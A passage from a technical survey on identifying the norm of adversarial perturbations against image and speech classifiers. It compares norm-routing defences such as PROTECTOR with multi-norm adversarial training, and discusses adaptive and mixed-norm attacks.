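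The second check makes it unlikely that the classifier had just learned which wrong labels each attack produces. The first check is weaker evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. For an attack that uses its full L2 budget, the mean squared error is exactly ε²/n, so the budget is easy to calculate from the true perturbation.

Attacks absent from the training data cause a larger drop in accuracy. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021), an earlier study of speech, classified common attacks with up to 90% accuracy but found that its models did not generalise well to new attack algorithms. When Ambati and colleagues withheld some attacks from training and had the classifier identify only their family (gradient-based, decision-based or universal), accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 84.7% for attacks seen in training. These families do not correspond to norms.

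One remedy is to let the system label an attack "unknown". In *AdvEst*, the equal error rate for separating known from unknown attacks was 9.1% when every recording contained an attack, and 38.0% when clean recordings were included. An investigator would therefore need good evidence of an attack before asking whether its type was known.

An attacker may also target the classifier itself. Moayeri and Feizi tested this on SimCat's detector, which separates clean from attacked images, but not on the version that identifies the threat model. They ran PGD with an L2 budget of 2 to fool both the image classifier and the detector. The detector's robustness to this attack was 39%, and adversarial training raised it to 72%. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test such attackers, and the DeClaW paper leaves this test to future work.

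### Traces of the victim model

Perturbations also carry information about the network that the attacker used to compute them. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023, presented at WACV 2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to infer four properties of that network: its architecture, convolution filter size, activation function and share of zero weights. They combined five architectures with three options for each of the other properties to get 135 victim models. The attacks were FGSM, NES and ZO-signSGD under L∞, Carlini–Wagner under L2, and PGD, AutoAttack and Square under both norms.

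The classifiers could infer these properties from new attacked images if the attack settings matched those in training. Inference was harder for unfamiliar attacks and architectures. Speech attacks leave similar traces. In a 2024 study, Joshi and colleagues identified which of four speaker-identification networks an attack had targeted with 72.3% accuracy, compared with about 25% by chance. ECAPA-TDNN was the easiest to recognise, probably because the other three were variants of the same ResNet.

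Such traces could cause errors in a norm classifier. If all the L2 attacks in its training data came from one victim model and all the L∞ attacks from another, it could learn to tell the models apart rather than the norms. Even with a balanced dataset, its accuracy may depend on the victim. When Ambati and colleagues trained a classifier on attacks against ResNet50, its accuracy in identifying the attack was 75.4% on new attacks against ResNet50, 73.6% on attacks against DenseNet121 and 69.8% on attacks against InceptionV3. These drops are modest, so most of what the classifier had learned did not depend on the victim. However, all three victims were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and accuracy might drop further on attacks against a less similar model.

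The same traces could help an investigator whose gradient tests have failed because the attacker used a substitute model. Yao and colleagues show that their method can reveal properties of the source model behind a transfer attack. An investigator could train a network with those properties and compare its gradient with δ. The match would be imperfect because the network's weights would still differ from those of the attacker's model, but it might be closer than the match between δ and the gradient of the model that the attacker fooled.

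## Checking that a classifier has identified the norm

A classifier that predicts the right norm may be relying on something merely correlated with it in the data, such as the attack algorithm or the length of the perturbation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls such a decision rule a shortcut. Its toy example is a network that should recognise objects by shape but learns to use their location instead. The network passes every test in which the objects stay in their usual places but fails when they move. High accuracy on new images from the same attacks therefore can't show that a classifier has learned the norm.

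*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition that carries over to norms. Let y be the norm, c the features that reflect how the norm shapes a perturbation, and s some other feature. Then s is spurious if

P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c) in training, but P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) in use.

The number of steps is spurious, for example, if every L2 attack in the training data took 1,000 steps and every L∞ attack took 100, but real attackers choose the number regardless of the norm. If c determines the norm, s adds no information about it. A classifier therefore gains most from shortcuts when the perturbation's shape is weak evidence of the norm, as it often is when the classifier sees only x′.

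### What can stand in for the norm

Goebel and colleagues showed that a network can distinguish between attacks that share the same norm. They trained it on clean images and 12 kinds of L∞ attack, which differed in algorithm (FGSM or PGD), step size, number of steps and source model. From the images alone, the network identified the correct class 92.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% by chance for 13 classes. If any of these features correlated with the norm in a dataset, a similar network could score well on norm labels without having identified the norm.

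The table lists features that can coincide with the norm, with examples where published experiments provide them.

| Feature | How it can give the norm away |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Ambati and colleagues ran each attack in their dataset under only one norm |
| Budget | Moayeri and Feizi used one budget per norm, and the L∞ budget allowed longer perturbations |
| Number of steps and step size | Souri and colleagues gave the Carlini–Wagner attack ten times as many steps under L2 as under L∞ |
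| Attack success | In the same data, Carlini–Wagner left a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 with 0.1% accuracy under L2 and 13.5% under L∞ |
| Clean images | Moayeri and Feizi made their ImageNet Carlini–Wagner attacks from 200 images outside the set used for the other attacks |
| Source model | Yao and colleagues could infer properties of the source model from attacked images |
| Software library | Two libraries may clip or round differently, or implement "L1" in different ways |

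Attack success matters because researchers often discard failed attacks. A weak attack leaves only the more easily fooled images in the dataset, so the classes contain different images.

Some of these problems are easy to avoid. Nicholson and Emanuele ran PGD for 250 steps with a step size of 2.5ε/250 under both L2 and L∞, so a classifier could not infer the norm from either setting, except through the effect of the budget ε itself.

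### The MITRE experiments

Dotter and colleagues at MITRE controlled only some of these features. They adapted all their attacks from one library, CleverHans, and ran them against AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They used FGSM and DeepFool under both L2 and L∞, but Carlini–Wagner only under L2. The researchers kept only successful attacks, balanced the classes, and trained a small convolutional network on the altered images.

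In one experiment, the network had to identify which of the three algorithms had produced an image. Carlini–Wagner always used L2, while the other two used either L2 or L∞. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each victim model, where chance is 33%.

| Data | Norm of FGSM and DeepFool | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 58 | 50 | 56 |
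| MNIST | L2 | 66 | 78 | 73 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 99 | 100 | 99 |

When FGSM and DeepFool use L∞, a network that could identify only the norm would classify every Carlini–Wagner image correctly and guess between the other two attacks, for an accuracy of 67%. All three CIFAR-10 results are below that. Carlini–Wagner was the only L2 attack, so whenever the network misclassified one of its images, it also got the norm wrong. This happened on 52% of the Carlini–Wagner images for AlexNet, 40% for VGG16 and 84% for ResNet50. The network had evidently not learned to identify the norm reliably, even though doing so would have raised its accuracy.

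The MNIST results are consistent with the network having identified the norm, but the norm cannot explain how it separated FGSM from DeepFool when both used L∞. It must have used another feature there, which may also have identified Carlini–Wagner. MNIST's black backgrounds probably made the task easier, because any grey in them comes from the attack, so part of δ is directly visible in x′. Photographs rarely have such a blank area. Dotter and colleagues noted the gap between the datasets and left the explanation to future work.

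Comparing the L2 and L∞ rows does not isolate the effect of the norm either, because the switch to L∞ changed two attacks at once and also changed their strength. The FGSM budgets were 1, 2 and 5 under L2 and 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2 under L∞. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those L∞ budgets allow L2 lengths of up to 1.66, 5.5 and 11.1 on CIFAR-10, so no pair of budgets matches. The rows show that the difficulty of naming an algorithm depends on the versions tested and on the dataset, but how much of that difficulty is due to the norm remains unknown.

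Dotter and colleagues also tested norm identification directly, by having the classifier separate the L2 and L∞ versions of one algorithm, where chance accuracy is 50%. On MNIST, it was right at least 99% of the time for both FGSM and DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for FGSM was 85% with AlexNet, 90% with VGG16 and 70% with ResNet50. The AlexNet figures must contain a mistake, because the accuracies listed for the two norms, 100% and 90%, average 95%. With ResNet50, the classifier identified every L∞ attack but only 40% of the L2 attacks, so an L∞ prediction would be correct only 62.5% of the time.

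Perturbation length could explain the FGSM results, but it is less likely to explain the DeepFool results, because DeepFool searches for a small perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the network was right 60% of the time with every victim model and for both norms. This is the study's best evidence that a network can detect the norm in an altered photograph, though the effect is small. DeepFool's perturbations still differ somewhat in length between the two norms. To first order, the smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches a decision boundary is 25% longer than the smallest L2 one if the gradient's entries are Gaussian, and 41% longer if they are Laplace.

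### What the hyperparameter results add

The same study tested whether a network could recognise an attack's settings. The table gives the range of accuracies, in percent, across the three victim models. For FGSM and DeepFool, there were three possible values, so chance accuracy is 33%.

| Attack | Setting | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 | Budget | 48–53 | 42–88 |
| FGSM, L∞ | Budget | 67–70 | 32 |
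| DeepFool, L2 | Overshoot | 32–33 | 49 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | Overshoot | 28–36 | 91–100 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Learning rate and confidence | 50–68 | 46–57 |

On CIFAR-10, the network could partly identify the FGSM budget, so a mismatch in budgets could help it identify the norm. DeepFool's overshoot setting controls how far the attack pushes an image past the decision boundary. The largest setting, 1.0, can make a perturbation nearly twice as long as the smallest, 0.01, yet the network couldn't distinguish the settings on CIFAR-10. It therefore probably didn't rely on a 25% to 41% difference in length to separate DeepFool's norms. This gives the 60% result some support, although the researchers trained a separate network for each task.

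The 32% result for FGSM under L∞ on MNIST is suspicious. An attack that raises black pixels by 0.03 should be easy to distinguish from one that raises them by 0.2, even just by measuring the background. Dotter and colleagues suggest that the network could not separate attacks that differ only in magnitude, but the network may have failed to train. Before concluding that an image contains no evidence, a researcher should try a simple rule such as a threshold.

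Dotter and colleagues tried to rule out magnitude as a shortcut by sorting the perturbations into bands of similar size, but the bands contained such unequal numbers of each attack that they could draw no conclusion. The network could also have used traces of the source model, which it named correctly 60% of the time for DeepFool on CIFAR-10, when chance was 33%. Accuracy on the norm was also 60%, but chance was 50%, so the source model left a clearer trace than the norm.

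### Crossing the norm with every other setting

A sound test starts with data in which no other feature predicts the norm. The researcher runs every algorithm under every norm, at several budgets and against several source models. For example, three algorithms, three norms, four budgets and three source models give 108 combinations. The software, file format and number of steps should be the same for every norm, or vary over the same range.

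Every combination should use the same clean images. The researcher should divide these into training and test sets before attacking them, so that versions of the same image never appear in both sets. Moayeri and Feizi took this precaution with their clean and attacked pairs. The L1 class should include both a concentrated attack and one that only rescales the gradient, with separate results for each.

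The researcher can then quickly check for remaining leaks by training a simple classifier on the suspect features alone, such as the perturbation's length and the victim's wrong label. If this classifier predicts the norm better than chance, a network could also use those features to predict it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, uses a similar check. It trains a separate classifier to predict which dataset a sample came from, since high accuracy means that shortcuts are available.

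### Matching budgets

To match budgets across norms, the researcher must choose a quantity to equalise, such as L2 length. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ attack that changes every coordinate by two levels has an L2 length of 0.435, which is also the matching L2 budget. An L1 perturbation with an effective sparsity of 37, the median for L1-APGD, has the same L2 length when its L1 norm is about 2.6.

Giving all perturbations the same length prevents a classifier from using length to identify the norm, but it makes some attacks weaker than others. An L2 attack does the most damage for its length, so L1 and L∞ attacks of the same length will fail more often. If the researcher discards the failed attacks, the L1 and L∞ classes will contain a higher proportion of images that are easy to attack, and the classifier may learn to recognise those images instead of the norm. Keeping the failed attacks avoids this,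 but the test will then include many images that didn't fool the attacked model.

The other choice is to adjust each budget until all the attacks fool the victim equally often. This is closer to what attackers do, and it keeps the classes similar after the researcher discards failed attacks. But it also makes length a clue again, because L1 and L∞ attacks need longer perturbations to succeed as often. A classifier may then seem good at recognising L∞ when it is only detecting longer perturbations. Budgets that equalise success against one model also may not do so against another.

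It is best to run the test both with and without equalizing the lengths of the perturbations. A drop in accuracy when the lengths are equal suggests that the classifier was using length. The researcher can also reuse the bands that Dotter and colleagues tried, but generate enough attacks under each norm to fill every band equally.

### Holding out algorithms, budgets and source models

To check whether a classifier will recognise the norm of an unfamiliar attack, the researcher excludes all of one algorithm's attacks from training, whatever their norm, and then tests the classifier on them. This test is needed even when the data are balanced.

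The withheld algorithm should differ substantially from those used in training. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one attack at a time. After training on FGSM, its macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed detections and false alarms, averaged 99.3% on related gradient attacks such as BIM and PGD but only 84.4% on the less similar TIPIM. By the same logic, withholding BIM while training on PGD would be too easy a test of a norm classifier. Withholding Square, which does not use gradients, would be a harder test.

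The researcher can also withhold only the L2 version of PGD, to see whether the classifier follows the algorithm or the norm.

The test should also include attacks computed on source models that weren't used in training, because testing on only one source model can miss a drop in accuracy. Ambati and colleagues trained an ordinary DenseNet121 classifier to identify attacks computed on another DenseNet121. It correctly identified 73.7% of new attacks on that model, but only 55.8% of attacks on ResNet50 and 53.8% on InceptionV3.

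For budgets and other numerical settings, the researcher can withhold intermediate values from training and test on them. Goebel and colleagues trained networks on PGD attacks with 8 or 16 steps, then tested them on attacks with 8, 12 or 16. The networks almost never confused 8 steps with 16, but the best root-mean-square error when estimating the number of steps from their outputs was 3.42. Always answering 12 would have given an error of 3.27 if all three step counts were equally common. The networks had apparently learned to recognise particular settings without learning to estimate the number of steps.

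With a linear classifier, the researcher can also see which features depend on a single source. *When Benchmarks Lie* retrains its classifier with each dataset removed in turn and computes

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. A value near 1 means that no removal reduces the weight much. A value near zero or below means that the feature owes its weight to one dataset. For norms, each "dataset" would be one algorithm, software library or source model.

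### Clean and unknown inputs

The test should include clean images, which some classifiers easily confuse with faint attacks. Souri's classifier recognised 12.0% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures when given only the images. The network that Goebel and colleagues trained without preprocessing labelled 24.4% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 as clean. Other classifiers recognise clean images easily, which can raise overall accuracy without any improvement in identifying the norm, so the researcher should report accuracy on attacked images separately.

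An "unknown" class covers attacks that used none of the candidate norms, such as patches, colour changes or PGD with p = 3. Some of these attacks should appear only at test time, because otherwise the class would contain only attacks the classifier saw in training. Dotter and colleagues left out such a class but recommended one for future work. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest the entropic loss, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when an input belongs to none of them.

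### Reading the results

Suppose a researcher tests two classifiers on 100 attacked images per norm. The table shows how many images each classifier assigned to each norm.

| True norm | A: L1 | A: L2 | A: L∞ | B: L1 | B: L2 | B: L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| L2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| L∞ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Classifiers A and B each label 200 of the 300 images correctly. This accuracy of 67% is twice the chance level of 33% and higher than the averages of 52% and 56% for sparse decomposition. But the two classifiers make different errors. Classifier A labels every L∞ image correctly but cannot distinguish L1 from L2, so it guesses between them at random. Classifier B never confuses L1 with L2, but it labels half of the images from each as L∞.

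The two classifiers also have the same accuracy on each norm (50%, 50% and 100%), so only the full table, known as a confusion matrix, shows how they differ. It also shows which predictions to trust. A prediction of L∞ is always right when it comes from classifier A but right only half the time when it comes from classifier B, and the reverse is true for predictions of L1 or L2.

Dotter and colleagues counted an attribution as successful if it beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin. Classifier A would pass, since its 200 correct answers are about 12 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance. But on L1 and L2 it gets 100 of 200 images right, which is what guessing between the two would give. The researcher should therefore compare the classifier's accuracy on each pair of norms with the chance level for that pair.

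## Using the inferred norm in a defence, and attackers who mix norms

A defender who can identify the norm can send each altered image to a classifier trained against that norm. There is good evidence that these specialised classifiers resist attacks under their own norm better than a general classifier does. It is less clear whether a defender can reliably choose the right one once attackers know how the defender chooses.

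### What a mismatched defence costs

Tramer and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 and another on L1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The L∞-trained classifier kept 71.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks. According to their conference slides, it kept about 16% against L1 attacks and about 9% against small rotations and shifts. The L1-trained classifier kept 66.2% against L1 attacks and 53.4% against L∞ attacks. Sending an attack to the wrong classifier therefore lowers accuracy by about 50 points for L1 attacks and about 18 points for L∞ attacks.

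If a router (a program that chooses the classifier) made no mistakes, these two classifiers would average 68.6%. The best single classifier that Tramer and Boneh trained against both norms averaged 64.1%. A router that misdirected 13% of the attacks under each norm would lose the whole advantage.

Kang and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when they tested 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training against one type sometimes made a classifier weaker against others.

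### Data on which L1 and L∞ robustness conflict

On some data, no classifier can resist both L1 and L∞ attacks. Tramer and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial dataset in which each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise;
- x₁ to x_d come independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

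The feature x₀ predicts the label well by itself, while each of the other d features predicts it only weakly. Suppose d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, so η = 0.02. One classifier could use only the sign of x₀, and another only the sign of the sum x₁ + … + x_d. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack, budget 0.04 | L1 attack, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95 | 95 | 0 |
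| Sign of the sum | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

An L∞ attacker who can change each input by up to 0.04 can't flip the sign of x₀, but can shift all 10,000 weak clues at once and so reverse their sum. An L1 attacker can turn x₀ from 1 to −1, but can move the sum, which has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, by only 2.

By the theorem, with an L∞ budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, every classifier has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

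To see why, suppose the L∞ attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η toward the wrong label and leaves x₀ alone. The weak features then look exactly as they would for label −y, while x₀ still fits label y. Now suppose the L1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀ and leaves the weak features alone. If the true label was −y, x₀ now fits y while the weak features still fit −y. An L∞ attack on an example labelled y and an L1 attack on an example labelled −y therefore produce inputs with the same distribution. Any label a classifier gives such an input is correct in one case and wrong in the other, so its average accuracy is 50%.

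By the same argument, no method can tell from x′ which norm the attacker used. Both labels are equally likely, so the altered inputs from the two attackers have the same overall distribution. The norm would be obvious from the perturbation δ, since the L1 attacker changes one feature by 2 and the L∞ attacker changes 10,000 features by 0.04.

A perfect router would raise average accuracy on these data from 50% to about 96%, but no such router can exist without access to δ. The theorem applies to every function from inputs to labels, including a router followed by specialised classifiers.

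Tramer and Boneh extend the result to any pair of norms p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2, such as 1.5 and 3. They caution that the dataset is much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not prove the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. The conflict is milder on CIFAR-10 than the theorem's limit, since a single classifier averaged 64.1%.

### PROTECTOR

PROTECTOR, the defence by Maini and colleagues, puts norm identification to practical use. It has two stages:

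1. A perturbation classifier examines the altered image and predicts which type of perturbation it contains.
2. A second classifier, adversarially trained against the predicted type, labels the image.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than five percentage points against attackers who could choose among L1, L2 and L∞. The researchers also report large gains on a wider set of attacks that included spatial changes and recolouring.

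The paper includes a proof, for a toy task, that adversarial examples of different perturbation types follow different distributions, so they can be distinguished. Such a proof has to depend on the data and on how the attackers behave, because the two attackers in the argument above produce identical distributions. A less careful L∞ attacker, who shifts every feature including x₀, is easy to recognise on the same data. In the numerical example, this attacker would leave x₀ at a distance of 0.96 or 1.04 from zero, whereas the L1 attacker would leave it at a distance of exactly 1. The L∞ attacker could avoid being recognised by leaving x₀ unchanged, without making the attack any less effective against either classifier in the table.

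According to Thaker and colleagues, an earlier method for classifying perturbations, apparently PROTECTOR, sorts attacks into only two groups, one for L1 and L2 attacks and one for L∞ attacks. L1 and L2 may be grouped together because they can be hard to tell apart, particularly when the L1 attack only rescales the gradient. Another possible reason is that the distinction matters less to the defence if one classifier resists both kinds of attack fairly well. How much accuracy the grouping loses depends on the specialised classifiers.

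### What routing is worth on MNIST

We can estimate the value of each routing rule from the MNIST results in Thaker and colleagues. The results cover classifiers trained against a single norm and one trained against all three by multi steepest descent (MSD). The budgets were 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent, and the first three rows assume the router never makes a mistake.

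| Defence | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each norm to its own classifier | 90.3 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| L1 and L2 both to the L2-trained classifier | 90.3 | 69.2 | 51.1 | 70.2 |
| L1 and L2 both to the L1-trained classifier | 90.3 | 38.7 | 74.6 | 67.9 |
| L∞-trained classifier for everything | 90.3 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 73.6 |
| MSD classifier for everything | 62.7 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 67.8 |

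Perfect routing beats the MSD classifier by about 10 points. Most of that gain disappears if the router can't separate L1 from L2. Guessing between them at random gives an average of 69.0%, slightly worse than always using the L2-trained classifier.

Misdirecting L∞ attacks reduces accuracy the most, because the L2-trained classifier gets only 0.4% of them right and the L1-trained classifier gets none. A router that sends both L1 and L2 attacks to the L2-trained classifier loses its lead over MSD if it misdirects 8% of the L∞ attacks. A router that separates all three norms and makes no other mistakes can misdirect about a third of the L∞ attacks before losing its lead.

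The sparse-decomposition method is not accurate enough to pass this test. If its mistakes are unrelated to how hard each image is to classify, using it as the router would give an average between 59.5% and 67.2%, depending on which wrong norms it outputs. Even the upper figure is below the MSD classifier's average.

Thaker and colleagues label the digit directly from the decomposition rather than using their method as a router. Their average accuracy is 82.8%, about 15 points above MSD. The comparison favours their method because the attacks on it targeted the original undefended network. The L1- and L2-trained classifiers scored almost zero against L∞ attacks, which suggests that the attacks on the trained classifiers targeted those classifiers themselves.

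On MNIST, the three specialised classifiers each label between 99.0% and 99.2% of clean images correctly, so the router's choice among them hardly affects clean accuracy. The MSD classifier labels 98.3% correctly.

### How stronger attacks change the estimate

The L∞-trained classifier scores 73.6% on its own, which is better than either router that groups L1 with L2. If that figure were reliable, a perfect router would add only 4.4 points, and a defender could reasonably do without one.

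That figure is probably too high. Tramer and Boneh used the same budgets to test their own L∞-trained MNIST classifier, whose first layer hides useful gradients from L1 and L2 attackers. When they included gradient-free attacks, the classifier's accuracy averaged only 38.2% over the three norms. It was 11.3% under L2 and, by subtraction, about 12% under L1. When the attacker could choose the best norm for each image, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

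The classifiers in the two studies are different, so the 73.6% would not necessarily fall to 38.2%. But Thaker and colleagues' attacks look weak for other reasons too. Their L2 and L1 attacks left an undefended network with 44.1% and 42.0% accuracy, compared with 8.5% and 12.4% in Tramer and Boneh's tests at the same budgets. DDN, another L2 attack, reduced the L∞-trained classifier's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.9% but did not reduce the L2-trained classifier's accuracy. The comparison included no gradient-free L1 or L2 attacks.

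Tramer and Boneh's figures provide another estimate of the value of routing. Their L∞-trained classifier kept about 91% accuracy against L∞ attacks, and their L2-trained classifier averaged about 70% over L1 and L2 attacks. A router that only separated L∞ from the other two norms would average about 77%, compared with 63.4% for the best classifier they trained against all three. Grouping L1 with L2 looks much better here than in the MNIST table, where the L2-trained classifier kept only 51.1% accuracy against L1 attacks.

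The gap of nearly 14 points is partly due to how Tramer and Boneh trained the single classifier, because they did not have MSD. The stronger attacks also change which mistakes matter. In the earlier table, the L∞-trained classifier is a fairly safe choice for an L1 or L2 attack, but on Tramer and Boneh's figures, sending it such an attack would reduce accuracy to about 12%.

### Training one classifier against several norms

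An alternative to routing is to train one classifier to resist attacks under all the norms, which removes the need to identify the norm. Tramer and Boneh proposed two ways to do this, both of which attack each training image under every norm. The "max" strategy trains on the attack that causes the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the attacks. Both need more compute with each added norm, since each norm needs its own PGD run. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) keeps the compute constant with stochastic adversarial training, which picks the attack type at random.

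In MSD, Maini and colleagues combine the norms within a single attack. Starting from δ = 0, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient at x + δ.
2. For each norm, take the best step and project the result onto that norm's ball.
3. Keep whichever of these candidates has the highest loss.

All the candidates start from the same point, so they share one gradient. The max strategy compares the norms only after each attack has finished, but MSD can change norm at every step, so it can reach perturbations that none of the separate attacks would find.

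Maini and colleagues measured accuracy against the union of the three norm balls, so an image counts as correct only if no attack under any of the norms succeeds. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, it reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6%.

Union accuracy is a stricter measure than the averages in the routing table. Suppose an attacker can choose the norm for each MNIST image and the router always identifies it. An image then counts as correct only if all three specialised classifiers classify it correctly, each under attack in its own norm. Their error rates are 9.7%, 30.8% and 25.4%, so the union accuracy is 69.2% if the errors overlap as much as possible and 34.1% if they never overlap. The router's average of 78.0% is therefore compatible with a union accuracy higher than MSD's or much lower.

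For single classifiers, union and average accuracy can be close. Tramer and Boneh's max-trained CIFAR-10 classifier had a union accuracy of 61.1% and an average of 64.1%, so most images were either safe under both norms or vulnerable under both. If the specialised classifiers behaved the same way, a perfect router could reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, a gain of about five points over the single classifier, which is similar to the gain reported for PROTECTOR. The single classifiers fitted their training data perfectly, so they fell short only on new images. Tramer and Boneh suggest that the classifiers may have memorised examples because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

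Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) place the router inside a single network. Their method, Gated Batch Normalization, splits the layers that standardise the network's internal values into parallel branches, one for each perturbation type. A small gating network separates inputs by type. The branches share the rest of the network, so this should need less storage than several complete classifiers. Liu's group report large improvements over earlier defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The gate still has to recognise the perturbation type, so attackers have the same incentive to mislead it.

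Later work on single classifiers still describes a conflict between norms. *Improving Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations Through the Lens of Uniform Stability* finds that L1, L2 and L∞ attacks affect the smoothness of the training problem differently. *RAMP* (2024) notes that most robust networks resist one perturbation type but remain vulnerable to others. The figures for MSD and PROTECTOR date from 2020 and 2022, and better training since then could have changed which approach does best. A defender should therefore compare current versions of both approaches under the same attacks.

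### Attackers who know about the router

Maini and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and optimises against it, faces a trade-off in which fooling PROTECTOR's perturbation classifier makes it harder to fool the specialised classifier that receives the image, and vice versa. They support this with a theoretical result and experiments.

The MNIST budgets make such a trade-off plausible. An L∞ attacker wants the router to choose the L2-trained classifier, which almost never withstands an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3. That classifier is trained to resist perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2, so the attacker probably needs a longer one. A perturbation that uses the full L∞ budget can have an L2 length of up to 8.4, but the router can use the extra length as a clue to the attack's norm. If the attacker shortens the perturbation to fit the L2 ball, the router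 may well choose the L2-trained classifier, but that classifier resists attacks of this kind.

Between these extremes, the attacker may find a perturbation long enough to defeat the L2-trained classifier that the router still classifies as an L2 attack. Whether one exists depends on the router. A neural network that identifies norms is itself vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and the norm balls don't prevent an attacker from using part of the budget to change its output. A rule based on the measured length of δ would be harder to fool, but the defender does not have δ.

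On the artificial data with one strong feature and many weak ones, there is no trade-off, because the L∞ attacker makes the perturbation unidentifiable just by leaving x₀ unchanged. Maini and colleagues' conclusion from their toy task therefore does not hold for all data, and a defender has to test whether it holds for the actual classifiers.

An adaptive test should not simply run PGD on the label that comes out at the end. The router makes a discrete choice, so a small change in the input usually leaves the choice the same, and the attacker gets no gradient that would help to change it. This could make the defence look stronger than it is. A better test treats each combination of norm and specialised classifier separately. For norm p and classifier q, the evaluator looks for a perturbation that maximises

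L(f_q(x + δ), y) + λ log r_q(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ,

where f_q is the specialised classifier, r_q is the probability that the router assigns to norm q, and λ sets the importance of misleading the router. With three norms and three classifiers there are nine such searches. An image counts as safe only if, in all nine, no perturbation both reaches classifier q and fools it. The evaluator should try several values of λ, and should add attacks that don't use gradients, given what they revealed about the L∞-trained MNIST classifier.

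A defender could also add random noise to the image before passing it to the router, which would make the router's choice less predictable. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise, so the evaluation should do the same. The noise would also hide some of the evidence about the norm, particularly when the perturbation is faint.

PROTECTOR's own designers measured the gain of more than five points. Until other researchers test the defence with searches like these, it is safer to treat the claimed trade-off as a reason attacks on the router may be difficult than as a guarantee.

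### Attacks that split the budget

All these defences assume that the attacker uses one norm at a time. Tramer and Boneh also study affine attacks, which divide the budget between two perturbation types. The attacker chooses a number β between 0 and 1 and adds two perturbations, one within β times the first budget and the other within (1 − β) times the second.

The eight-coordinate gradient used earlier, g = (4, −3, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), makes a convenient example. Suppose the budgets are 2 for L1 and 0.5 for L∞, and the attacker uses half of each. The L1 part changes the first coordinate by 1, and the L∞ part changes every coordinate by 0.25. The sum is

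δ = (1.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

The mixed perturbation has an L1 norm of 3 and an L∞ norm of 1.25, so it violates both of the original budgets. An investigator would probably infer an L2 constraint, which the attacker never used. The perturbation's effective sparsity is 4.5, close to the 4.18 of the one-step L2 attack. Its Hölder ratios, which compare its loss gain with the largest possible under each norm, are 0.57 for L1, 0.87 for L2 and 0.48 for L∞. Only the individual changes reveal the mixture, because seven of the eight have exactly the same size.

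Mixing the norms does not make the attack stronger against a linear classifier. In this example, the pure L1 attack raises the loss by 8, the pure L∞ attack by 5.65, and the mixture by 6.83, halfway between them. The mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two pure effects and can't exceed the larger one, so a linear classifier that resists both pure attacks also resists every mixture. Tramer and Boneh prove this for any two Lp norms and extend it to classifiers that are linear within the two norm balls.

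Their experiments compared affine attacks with attacks that use the better of two pure types for each image. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers trained with the max strategy.

| Images | Perturbation types | Best pure attack | Affine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |

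The drop for L∞ and L1 is only three points on a test of 1,000 images, and Tramer and Boneh conclude that mixing these norms does not make an attack meaningfully stronger. Mixing L∞ with rotations and shifts does make it stronger, and they prove that this must happen for certain linear classifiers.

The result for linear classifiers applies only to a classifier that resists both pure L1 and pure L∞ attacks, so it does not cover a router, whose specialised classifiers each resist only one. A mixture sent to the L∞-trained classifier still contains an L1 part with half the usual budget, which that classifier has not learned to resist.

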